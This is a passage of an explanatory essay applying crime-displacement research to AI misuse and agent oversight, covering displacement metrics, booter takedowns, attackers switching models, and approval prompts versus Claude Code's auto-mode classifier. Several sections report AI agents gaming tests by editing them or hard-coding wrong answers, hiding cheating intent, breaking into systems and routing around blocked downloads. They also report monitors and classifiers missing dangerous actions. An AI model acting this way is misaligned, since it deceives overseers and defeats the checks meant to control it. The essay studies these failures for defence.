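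Guerette and Bowers had enough data from thirteen of the studies to compare the crime displaced to nearby areas with the original reduction. When crime did move, the increase nearby tended to be smaller than the reduction in the target area, so the measures were still worthwhile on average. Two reviews from the 1990s had reached similar conclusions. In one, 30 of 33 studies found little or no displacement.

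### How to measure the share that moved

To compare the crime that moved with the crime that a measure prevented, researchers often use the weighted displacement quotient, which Bowers and Johnson introduced in 2003. Ratcliffe and Breen (2011), in *Crime Diffusion and Displacement*, explain how it works. The researcher counts crimes in three areas: the target area (A), a nearby area where displaced crime would probably go (B), and a control area that indicates the general trend (C). Each count covers a period before the measure (0) and a period of the same length after it starts (1). The quotient is

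(B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

The denominator measures the change in the target area relative to the control area, and the numerator does the same for the nearby area. Suppose crimes fall from 200 to 120 in the target area and rise from 100 to 110 nearby, while the control area stays at 400.

- Nearby area: 110/400 − 100/400 = 0.275 − 0.25 = 0.025
- Target area: 120/400 − 200/400 = 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2
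- Quotient: 0.025 ÷ −0.2 = −0.125

The measure prevented 80 crimes in the target area, but ten moved nearby, so displacement offset an eighth of the gain and left a net reduction of 70 crimes. A quotient of −1 would mean that displacement cancelled the whole gain, and anything below −1 that the measure did more harm than good. A positive quotient indicates diffusion. If crimes in the nearby area had fallen from 100 to 90, for instance, the quotient would be +0.125. These interpretations apply only if crime in the target area fell relative to the control area. Otherwise, there was no gain to displace and the sign of the quotient is misleading.

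The choice of control area can greatly change the answer. Suppose the counts in the other two areas are the same, but crimes in the control area fall from 400 to 320 because crime is falling across the city. Without the measure, we would then expect 160 crimes in the target area and 80 nearby. The measure prevented only 40 crimes in the target area, and there were 30 more than expected nearby. The quotient is −0.75, which means the increase nearby offset three quarters of the reduction in the target area.

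The nearby area is also difficult to choose. Displaced crime may occur outside an area that is too small, while ten extra crimes will go unnoticed among thousands in one that is too large. Ratcliffe and Breen advise against simply drawing a ring around the target, because a river or a busy road may mark the edge of the territory that offenders know. They applied the method to extra police patrols in Camden, New Jersey, and found that crime fell markedly in the target area and also declined in the surrounding zone.

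Later reviews pooled the size of the changes instead of counting the studies that found one. A review of police operations concentrated on small areas found usable data in 16 evaluations, and an updated review covered situational measures. In both, diffusion was at least as likely as displacement to nearby areas. The two reviews share some evaluations, so their findings are not fully independent. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014) pooled 20 studies of larger areas. It found that the measures reduced crime on average, with no significant displacement or diffusion overall.

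### Evidence that crime moves

The strongest evidence against this optimistic picture comes from Bogotá, Colombia. In 2016 the city randomly assigned 1,919 high-crime streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, better city services such as lighting and cleaning, both, or neither. In *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021) found only modest and uncertain reductions in crime on the streets that received extra patrols or services. Property crime seemed to move to nearby streets. The researchers could rule out a reduction in total crime of more than 2 or 3 percent.

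This experiment was randomised and much larger than most earlier studies, so it deserves more weight than any single evaluation in the reviews. But a patrol raises an offender's risk of being caught only while the officers are in sight, whereas an immobiliser makes a car harder to steal at any hour. A phone thief can also find similar phones one street away. The researchers found tentative evidence that homicides and rapes fell by about 5 percent across the city, and suggested that a police presence may prevent crimes of passion more easily than calculated ones.

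Between 2004 and 2006, British banks replaced signatures for card payments in shops with a chip in the card and a four-digit code. Fraud with lost and stolen cards fell. But fraud on purchases made by internet, telephone or post, where the shop could not read the chip, rose from about £150 million in 2004 to about £330 million in 2008, according to the payments industry. Total card fraud rose from about £505 million to £610 million over the same period.

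Online shopping was growing quickly in those years, so some of the rise would have happened anyway. By 2011, after banks and shops had added further checks, total losses were down to about 340 million pounds. Even so, for several years the new obstacle in shops coincided with more fraud overall. A criminal with a stolen card number could use it online without having to learn much.

Obstacles can also lose their effect as offenders adapt. When the immobiliser was new, thieves could hardly defeat it, so they stole keys from showrooms, restaurants and homes, or towed the car away. About ten years later, some had learned to reprogram the car's electronics and start the engine without the original key. This took preparation and technical knowledge, which put it beyond most occasional thieves. *The great American car crime decline* (Farrell, 2025) describes a similar contest in the United States.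 Vehicle theft there fell gradually, by 80 percent between 1990 and 2020, as secure cars replaced older ones and manufacturers responded to new techniques.

Criminals who adapt to an obstacle do not always succeed. After British post offices installed screens to prevent robberies over the counter, some robbers tried sledgehammers, with little success. Even when a new method works, crime can still end up lower than before. After one English scheme gated the alleys behind houses, burglars gradually switched to front doors and other ways in, but burglary in the area still fell substantially.

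Studies can also miss displacement when offenders move to another police force's area or to a crime that victims rarely report. The criminologist Ken Pease gave the example of burglars who switch to different crimes from one another, such as robbery, cheque fraud or drug dealing. The extra crimes would be indistinguishable from the normal variation in each category, and "even total displacement would be undetectable". Studies can likewise miss diffusion, when crime falls in distant places they don't measure. A finding of no displacement therefore usually applies only to the places and offences that the researchers checked, often for a year or two.

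### What predicts displacement

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing names three factors that make displacement more likely: strong motivation, familiarity with an alternative, and an alternative close at hand. These factors fit the cases above reasonably well, but researchers derived them mostly from theory and from reviewing finished studies, and have rarely tested them by predicting the outcome of a new measure.

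People who depend on crime, whether to pay for an addiction or to earn a living, have a reason to look for another target when one becomes harder. Someone who only takes an occasional opportunity to shoplift will probably not drive to a distant supermarket because the local one has installed better security. But even experienced offenders do not always persist. When Bennett and Wright interviewed burglars in the 1980s, only 43 percent said that they would look for another target after an obstacle stopped them. Some took the failure as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day.

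Offenders tend to stay near places they know and to use methods they have used before, and displacement is less likely when the alternative is less familiar. In Jersey City, researchers observed and interviewed people involved in prostitution and drug dealing while police targeted their areas. Ratcliffe and Breen report that many resisted moving and starting again elsewhere. Even a determined offender needs time to learn a new area or skill, so crime falls in the meantime.

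That protection can disappear quickly if someone else shares the knowledge. In the early 2020s, videos on social media showed American teenagers how to start certain Kia and Hyundai cars that lacked an immobiliser. Thefts of those models rose steeply, although the cars had been just as easy to steal before.

Crime is also more likely to move when offenders have an alternative close at hand. British car thieves could still target millions of older cars without steering locks on the same streets, and fraudsters could still use bank cards online. By contrast, new identification procedures greatly reduced cheque fraud in Sweden, and researchers found no sign that offenders had switched to other likely crimes. Better security at cash machines in New York and Los Angeles did not lead to more bank robberies either, since robbing a bank is very different from robbing someone who has just withdrawn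 money.

Calling every new supplier would therefore probably stop an accounts clerk who notices one easy chance to steal and knows no other way. A gang that makes its living from false invoices would move on to the next company, and might lose only an afternoon if that company made no calls.

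## Do the findings about crime hold for people using agents, and for agents themselves?

The findings hold in part. Obstacles still stop some people who use agents, but because agents make switching easier, a larger share of blocked crime probably shifts to other methods or targets. Nobody has measured that share. Agents themselves sometimes behave better after a warning, and in one experiment they stopped cheating altogether when given a clear rule. But theories of crime may not explain agents' behavior the way they explain burglars'.

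### How agents change the predictors of displacement

Blocked offenders are more likely to try something else when they are strongly motivated, know of an alternative, and have one close at hand. Many, like the burglars Bennett and Wright interviewed, give up when an obstacle stops them. An agent doesn't make its user want the money more, but it takes over the tiring part of the work. If it fails at midnight, it can start on the next target a second later, and its user may not hear about the failure until morning.

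The need for familiarity with a criminal method probably changes most. Car thieves took about ten years to learn how to get around the immobiliser. An agent starts with broad technical knowledge and can look up much of the rest, so its user no longer has to learn a method before switching to it. This applies mainly to crimes committed on computers, since the 2025 laboratory trial found little sign that AI replaces practical skill.

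Alternative targets are also easier to reach online. A burglar who avoids one street has to walk to another, but someone attacking companies over the internet can reach thousands of them without moving. *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (Ife, Davies and colleagues, 2019) argues that criminologists' methods can help against online crime, but that researchers need an online equivalent of a place. It proposes defining one by its location, state and function. The lack of an equivalent matters for measuring displacement, because the usual calculation requires a nearby area where the crime might have moved.

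An agent can retry a fraud much faster than a person can. Suppose each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 9.6 percent for 10 attempts and 99.3 percent for 500. A person who needs an afternoon for each attempt might stop after ten, while an agent could make 500 overnight. A defence that was good enough against the person would then almost certainly fail against the agent.

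This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If they all fail for the same reason, such as a missing permission, the 500th is no more likely to work than the first. The 1 percent could also mean that one company in a hundred has left a way in, in which case easy retries favour offenders who will accept any target. Attacking 500 companies once each would succeed at about five, while attacking a single well-protected company 500 times would achieve nothing.

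A defender can limit the number of attempts, make each one much less likely to work, or require the attacker to spend something on each one. If each attempt has a 0.01 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is only 4.9 percent.

### What happened when researchers put a price on email

In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed curbing junk email by making the sender's computer solve a time-consuming puzzle before sending each message, a requirement now known as proof-of-work. The recipient's computer could check the answer almost instantly. Someone who sent a few dozen emails a day would hardly notice the delay, but a spammer who sent tens of thousands would run out of computing time.

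Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. A spammer's computer cost up to a dollar a day to run, and the spammer might want to earn another dollar from it. Spammers had at times charged 0.1 cents per email, so 2,000 emails a day would bring in those two dollars. Each puzzle would have to take at least 43 of the day's 86,400 seconds to keep spammers below that number.

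But spammers often used other people's computers, which they had infected with viruses, so they didn't pay to run them. If spammers controlled a million such machines, cutting spam to 1 percent of legitimate email would mean limiting each machine to about 250 messages a day, so the puzzle for each message would have to take nearly six minutes.

Both limits would have hindered some legitimate users, even though the average computer sent only about 60 legitimate emails a day. A spammer's machine works around the clock, so the daily limits come to about 83 and 11 emails an hour. An honest user may exceed those rates by sending a whole day's messages at once. Laurie and Clayton examined the logs of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider and found that the looser limit would have inconvenienced 5 percent of legitimate users and the stricter one 13 percent.

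A fee or delay on every agent action would have the same problem. Honest companies also use agents for thousands of small tasks, often in bursts, and some attackers don't pay for their own computing. Anthropic reports that the activist who attacked European political organisations worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that let a program use a model. Any fee would have been charged to the keys' owners.

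Later proposals tried to spare honest senders. According to CircleID, a website about internet infrastructure, Camp and Liu suggested combining the puzzle with a record of each sender's past behaviour, because a computer that suddenly starts sending email is more than 95 percent likely to be sending spam. Gardner-Stephen's *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* proposes requiring the puzzle only for suspected spam. Selective friction like this is fairer, but it works best against strangers, and an attacker with a stolen API key benefits from its owner's good reputation.

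### From one model to another

In July 2026, Unit 42 described a hacker in China whose main agent ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek and received instructions through a messaging app. The hacker had also set up four other Chinese models and tested coding tools from Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked some requests, and that when the attempts continued, it disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign.

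This looks like displacement from a strict model to a permissive one, though Unit 42 says only that the American companies' safeguards "likely" led to the choice. Convenience could also explain the choice, because the hacker could use DeepSeek directly but reached the American tools through an intermediary. Anthropic does not sell access in China.

The agent also changed targets by itself. In one session, from which Unit 42 recovered only one instruction from the hacker, the agent began with a program that only 84 organisations seemed to be running. One had a vulnerable version, but its settings blocked the attack. The agent decided the program was not worth more effort, compared ten families of software, and chose one with about 25,000 installations in China. It sampled some of these, found three vulnerable versions, and failed again because the attack needed a page that did not require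 a login. It then tried more than 50 others without success.

Across the campaign, the hacker and the agent went after more than 460 targets. Unit 42 confirmed that the hacker, working by hand, stole data from three organisations and took control of 11 other systems. As far as anyone knows, the agent's attacks compromised nobody. The agent shifted its efforts very quickly, but two ordinary obstacles, a setting and a login page, stopped it on every target it tried. Unit 42 considers this a narrow escape, since companies with weaker settings would have been vulnerable.

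Unit 42 could see all this only because the agent started a file server in the wrong folder, which exposed the hacker's logs, tools and list of targets. Without that mistake, OpenAI would have known that it had disabled an account, but probably not where its user went next.

A banned user can also return to the same model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect material from Claude for training their own models. The companies bought access from resellers, who opened a new account whenever Anthropic banned one. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, so each ban removed about 0.005 percent of its capacity. This is a different kind of misuse from hacking, but a hacker could respond to a ban in the same way. A ban is weak friction unless new accounts are hard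 to open or the model's provider can recognise the network as a whole.

Resellers are not always a good alternative, however. Anthropic's September report describes a group that sold cheap access to Claude, secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model, and stole their passwords. The same report describes a criminal who wanted a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. This person tried more than a dozen routes and attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, but never got access. Displacement theory would predict success, because the criminal had a strong motive, capable agents and many alternatives. The attempt still harmed other companies, because the criminal stole API keys along the way.

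### How far behind is the next best model?

A refusal does more to prevent misuse when the next model available to the offender is much less capable. For many offenders, the last resort is an open-weight model, which they can run without a company monitoring their use. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyberattack tests as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

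Models can improve a lot in a few months. GPT-6 Astra solved the AISI network that GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed to solve. Denying an attacker the newest model may therefore prevent an attack today, but an open-weight model will probably be able to carry it out before long. In the meantime, defenders can repair the weaknesses that the newest models find. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's warning that the shorter lag between frontier and open-weight models leaves defenders less time to make these repairs.

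The gap isn't closing on every measure. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) used a general index of ability from the research group Epoch AI and put the average lag since January 2026 at four months, slightly more than the three months the group found in October 2025. Even a stable lag gives only temporary protection, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can also remove the model's guardrails.

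### Faster adaptation

Agents can also help an offender adapt to a preventive measure. Security software commonly recognises malware that defenders have seen before, so spies and criminals have to rewrite their tools, which takes time and money. Anthropic's September report describes an espionage group, probably Russian, whose agents checked whether security products recognised its malware. When one did, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer recognised it, then prepared it for use again.

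Anthropic concludes that a capable attacker can now, at least in theory, rebuild tools faster than defenders can learn to detect them. It does not report how long either side took, so the case shows that an attacker has automated the rebuilding, but not that rebuilding is always faster than detection. Rebuilding also helps only against defences that look for known tools.

### How long online crime falls after a takedown

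The best measurements of displaced online crime come from studies of booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. These attacks flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Customers pay 10 or 20 dollars a month and need almost no technical skill, so a booter, like an agent, lets people commit a crime they could not carry out alone.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) and *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) measured what happened when police and others disrupted this market. Both studies counted attacks partly with decoy computers that booters mistook for machines they could exploit, and compared the weekly totals with what the long-term trend and the time of year would predict.

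| Measure | Fall in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| A hacking forum closes its booter market, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Police close one large booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 15 web addresses, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
| Police seize 49 web addresses, December 2022 | 20–40% | At most about 6 weeks |
| Police seize 13 web addresses, May 2023 | No clear effect | – |

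These falls were substantial, but all were temporary. As the market recovered from the 2018 seizures, one surviving booter took about 60 percent of it. Of the 48 booters seized in December 2022, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. Those 25 attracted 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than before, yet the number of attacks recovered, perhaps because customers found new services. By May 2023 the remaining owners were better prepared, and all 11 booters that police closed that month returned. Vu and colleagues also warn that the takedown may account for only part of the fall in December 2022, because attacks often decline around Christmas.

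Some cheaper measures worked surprisingly well. PayPal closed accounts used by booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks. At one large booter, only 11 percent of the customers who had paid by PayPal switched to Bitcoin. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search adverts warning young people that these attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American targets continued to rise. The adverts cost a few thousand pounds, but according to Vu and colleagues, their effect disappeared soon after the campaign ended.

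Both measures relied on customers who were not very committed and would rather give up than learn a new way to pay. If an agent did the searching and paying, the inconvenience would matter less, and its user might never see the warning. But automation alone doesn't make customers switch sellers. Months after police had seized one booter, a customer's program was still sending it orders for attacks, apparently because nobody had noticed it was gone. An agent might have noticed and looked for another seller.

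### Does blocking misuse in one place reduce it elsewhere?

None of these reports on AI misuse measures diffusion of benefits, so we don't know whether strict safeguards on one model reduce misuse of others. The booter studies contain hints that diffusion of benefits can happen online. After police closed one large booter in April 2018, the two biggest remaining ones also carried out fewer attacks for a while. After the December 2022 seizures, a popular directory of booters shut itself down, and forum users began to describe the business as risky.

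Diffusion depends on offenders not knowing exactly what a measure covers. AI companies don't publish everything their monitoring detects, which could make a cautious offender avoid all of their models. But an open-weight model running on a private computer is widely known to be unmonitored. Offenders can pick it out as easily as an old car without an immobiliser, which favours displacement.

Measuring either effect would require counts from several companies before and after one of them tightened its safeguards. A single company can't do it, because its count falls by one whether a banned user gives up or moves to a competitor.

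### When the agent is the one to deter

In the incidents of July 2026, agents broke into real systems although no person intended it. In a November 2026 study, Lemieux and Abouzeid ask whether theories about human offenders fit such behaviour. They examine 18 documented incidents and look for three kinds of people or organisations that can prevent a crime. A handler restrains the offender, as a parent might, a guardian protects the target, and a place manager, such as a shopkeeper, controls the setting.

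In the Hugging Face break-in, the handler, the place manager and the guardian all failed. OpenAI should have been the handler, but it was not monitoring the agents' reasoning. It also managed the place, an internal software store through which the agents reached the internet. Hugging Face's security system was the guardian, and it detected the attack but did not alert the staff on call. This analysis is useful because it identifies who could have intervened, and it does not require a theory of the agents' goals.

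Lemieux and Abouzeid also find sequences that resemble displacement. The agents rebuilt their message board four days after OpenAI wiped it. In another incident, an agent tried to download a public dataset from an Australian government agency's website. When the website blocked the download, the agent fetched the same file from a server the agency used to prepare new pages.

The study claims only that these events have the structure the theories describe, not that the same causes produced them. Several of the events also have a simpler explanation. Training rewards a model for completing tasks, so when one route is blocked, the model will try another, as it would with a harmless programming error.

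Other parts of the theories apply poorly to agents. Extra effort deters a burglar because the burglar has to make it, but an agent's operator pays for the agent's effort, and the agent's victims bear the harm. One well-known theory attributes crime to impulsiveness, but the agents in Anthropic's incidents persisted for 10 to 34 hours.

A developer can change the agent as well as its setting. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of its incidents, Mythos 5 acted harmfully in about 80 percent of runs and newer models in about 30 percent. But retraining can backfire. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, a model that was penalised for writing about cheating in its reasoning kept cheating but learned to hide its intentions. Lemieux and Abouzeid compare this to offenders who respond to punishment by changing how they offend. They call it an analogy because there is no evidence that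 training affects a model the way fear of punishment affects a person.

### A warning and a clearer rule

Ozer and Nti (2026) tested deterrence directly in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*. They gave agents 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. In a temperature task, for example, the wrong test expected 100 degrees Celsius to equal 210 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 212. The researchers told the agents to follow the specification and not edit the tests, and said they would accept the work when all the tests passed. No agent could meet all these conditions honestly. An agent counted as cheating if it edited the tests or wrote code to satisfy the wrong one.

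Five models completed 600 episodes in total. In half of the episodes, the instructions included a warning that a human auditor would review every change to a file. The estimated effect of the warning was a 40 percent reduction in the odds of cheating, but the data were compatible with anything from a 65 percent reduction to a 2 percent increase. After correction for testing several hypotheses, the result was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore does not establish whether the warning worked.

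The results also varied widely between models, which the average does not show. Ozer and Nti later added two more models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Kimi K3. They treat the comparison by model as exploratory because they had not planned it in advance.

| Model | Cheated without the warning | Cheated with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
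| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% |

The warning did affect the reasoning of some models that cheated anyway. The possibility of detection came up in DeepSeek's reasoning in 18 percent of the episodes where it cheated without the warning and 53 percent of those where it cheated with it. In one episode, Qwen's reasoning included a prediction that a human auditor would understand why it had to change the test, so telling an agent about an auditor can apparently lead it to prepare an excuse.

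Asking the models beforehand would not have revealed this behavior. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut in all 200 hypothetical dilemmas but cheated in 86 percent of the programming tasks.

Finally, Ozer and Nti ran 280 more episodes with a short addition to the instructions, telling models that the specification took priority and that they could leave the incorrect test failing and report the conflict. No model cheated, whereas the five that had cheated before did so in 88 percent of the comparable episodes. This comparison was also exploratory, but chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

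A criminologist might say that the new instruction removed an excuse. It is at least as plausible that the original instructions were contradictory and the models had resolved the contradiction in different ways. In that case, the result shows the effect of clear instructions more than of deterrence, and it may not apply to an agent that knows exactly which rule it is breaking. The new instruction also combined a rule with permission to leave the task unfinished, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

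That permission may matter a great deal when someone adds friction to an agent's work. In another exploratory result, the three original models that cheated did so more often when told they had already failed repeatedly, with the rate rising from 68 to 86 percent. An obstacle also makes an agent fail repeatedly, so it could push the agent towards a worse route to the same goal. With the clarified instructions, agents under the same pressure never cheated, because they had an acceptable way to stop.

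## Do approval prompts bring the lost check back?

Approval prompts bring back the pause between steps, but people who answer many of them rarely use the pause to check anything. In the largest test so far, testers approved about six in every seven dangerous commands. An automated reviewer did far better on the same commands, though it can miss dangers that aren't visible in a command's text.

### What a prompt gives the person who answers it

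The approval prompt is the most common form of deliberate friction for agents. Claude Code originally showed one by default before every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. A shell command is a typed instruction to the computer that can do anything from listing files to deleting them.

The user has the authority to stop the work, which is one of the four conditions for a useful check. The other three are weaker. Users start an agent to save time, so they have little time to review it, and they want the task finished, which is also what the agent is instructed to do. They often learn little from the prompt, too. Most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows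 whatever is in the script to run.

Prompts can stop an accident or an outsider who has hijacked the agent, but a user who intends harm will approve the action, as the spies in the 2025 campaign did at each stage.

### Honest users find a way around

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Even careful users could have an approval rate that high. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who rejects only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9 percent. But the same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents before it starts a task. People reject plans for many reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design, so the rejection rate is better evidence that they read plans than that they catch dangers in them.

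Many users have also switched prompts off. Anthropic found that 62 percent had either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered any Python program, which in practice allows almost anything.

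These users don't want to cause damage. They avoid the prompts because they take time, and the product offers a setting for doing so. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect habit or a deadline more than growing trust in the agent.

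The result sometimes shows up in accident reports. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had not explained what the command would do. (A few reports involved both.)

### A second model as the reviewer

Claude Code's alternative, auto mode, gives most of these decisions to a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks each action. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the harness first lets through actions it treats as low-risk, such as reading files and editing files in the project folder, where the user can usually review and undo changes later. Most other actions go to the classifier.

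The classifier works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons through the same information at greater length and decides whether to block it. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of harmless actions, and the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of them.

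Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's commands, but removes the agent's explanations and everything the agent has read, because the agent's arguments or text on a hostile web page might lead the classifier to a bad decision. Unlike the nurses in the primed checks, the classifier judges each command without first seeing the agent's reasoning.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the harness goes back to asking the user, or ends the run if no user is present. This limit is a sensible precaution, because Ozer and Nti found that some agents cheated more when told they had failed repeatedly.

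Anthropic also tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the classifier missed 17 percent of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

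### The test with 1,053 people

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans and published a study to support the change. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study but were not told which behaviour it measured. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment and answered its approval prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

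The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6 percent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic's figures allow a fuller comparison:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If the testers and the classifier had both reviewed every command, they would have caught only six more than the classifier alone. Had their misses been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. People and the classifier apparently tended to miss the same commands, perhaps because some were harder to recognise. A person who has to answer every prompt therefore adds almost nothing to this classifier. Someone who saw only the rare cases that the classifier referred to them might be more alert, but the study did not test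 that.

The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17 percent of dangerous commands early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a person answers many prompts, probably explains this drop, but it can account for only a small part of the failure because testers missed five in six dangerous commands even near the beginning. Most of them may never have read the prompts closely, or may not have understood what the commands would do.

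### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic was defending its own new default, and it benefits commercially when agents run longer. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. This conflict of interest is a reason to examine the design closely, but the gap between 13.6 and 89 percent is too large for a small bias to explain.

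The testers were not working on their own projects. A developer would probably look harder at a command that deletes their own customer database. Paid testers may also assume that a test environment is safe, in which case approving a dangerous command is not much of a mistake. The 13.6 percent figure is therefore probably too low for careful professionals. The usage data suggest that many real users aren't careful, but they don't measure what share of dangerous commands those users catch.

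The comparison also leaves out false alarms. A reviewer who refuses everything will catch every dangerous command, so a fair test would also count how many harmless commands each reviewer refused. The 0.4 percent from Anthropic's earlier test suggests that the classifier was not blocking everything.

More importantly, the planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas an agent's worst mistakes can look like part of the job. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier version of auto mode on tasks that left the target or the risk of an action deliberately unclear. It missed 81 percent of the actions that went too far. One reason was that the classifier never reviewed edits inside the project folder, which made up 37 percent of all actions that changed something. Of the actions it did review, it missed 70 percent of the unsafe ones and wrongly blocked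 32 percent of the safe ones. The researchers chose difficult tasks on purpose, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. People might do just as badly, but nobody has tested them on the same tasks.

Anthropic's evidence from real work is harder to interpret. The company used a model to grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from users who had agreed to share their data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

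Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the kind of work they did. The rates also depend on how many sessions are flagged. Suppose each mode has six serious accidents in 1,000 sessions. If the safety systems flag 95 manual sessions and 250 automatic ones, including all the accidents, the rates would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent even though auto mode prevented nothing. Anthropic would need to report serious harm as a share of all sessions to rule this out.

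Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave the classifier a harder test by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. It showed Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded and kept others secret. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Among the secret attacks, the improved version caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the original had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. The results on the secret attacks are good evidence that the improvement applies beyond the examples Anthropic had studied. The 7 percent miss rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, because these attacks were more malicious than anything an agent would normally do.

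In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer and commentator Simon Willison (2026) agreed that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that it still let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands, and he asked for more independent confirmation. Anthropic's engineers had earlier called the classifier "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action. The company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

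### Dangers that the command doesn't show

Willison's main worry was a command that looks harmless but runs malicious code. An outsider could publish a software package whose instructions tell the agent to first download some necessary files with a second package, which steals the user's data. A classifier that reads only the command would have little basis for blocking it.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness with 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a harmless counterpart with the same request and command. The paper's system, Caper, runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace, records what it does, and gives the record to a reviewing model. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the workspace and explains why.

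With Claude Code's own auto mode, 62.7 percent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 6.9 percent with Caper. Both systems used the same approving model, so the difference came from the review process, mainly from the information given to the model. When Wu and colleagues ran their reviewing model without the record of effects, it blocked 62 percent of the harmless twins, up from 1 percent with the record. A stricter reviewer would not have solved the problem, because the dangerous and harmless commands were identical.

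The advantage was smaller on a broader set of tasks, where replacing auto mode with Caper reduced harm from 14.8 to 10.0 percent. Caper can't undo anything that leaves the isolated copy, such as an email or a payment, so its designers switched off network access. They also didn't test it against an attacker who knows about the trial run and delays the damage until afterwards.

An agent and its reviewer can therefore miss the same problem even if the reviewer ignores everything the agent says. For example, both may have only the name of a script. Using a reviewer model from another company wouldn't help unless that model also received new information.

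### Does supervising an agent wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents tires people and gradually destroys the abilities they need to do it. A good supervisor has to know the agent's plan, what it has done so far and what could go wrong. But agents produce more text than anyone can follow, and people who no longer do the work themselves lose the skill to judge it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, because operators of a reliable system get little practice and so are least prepared when it fails and they have to step in.

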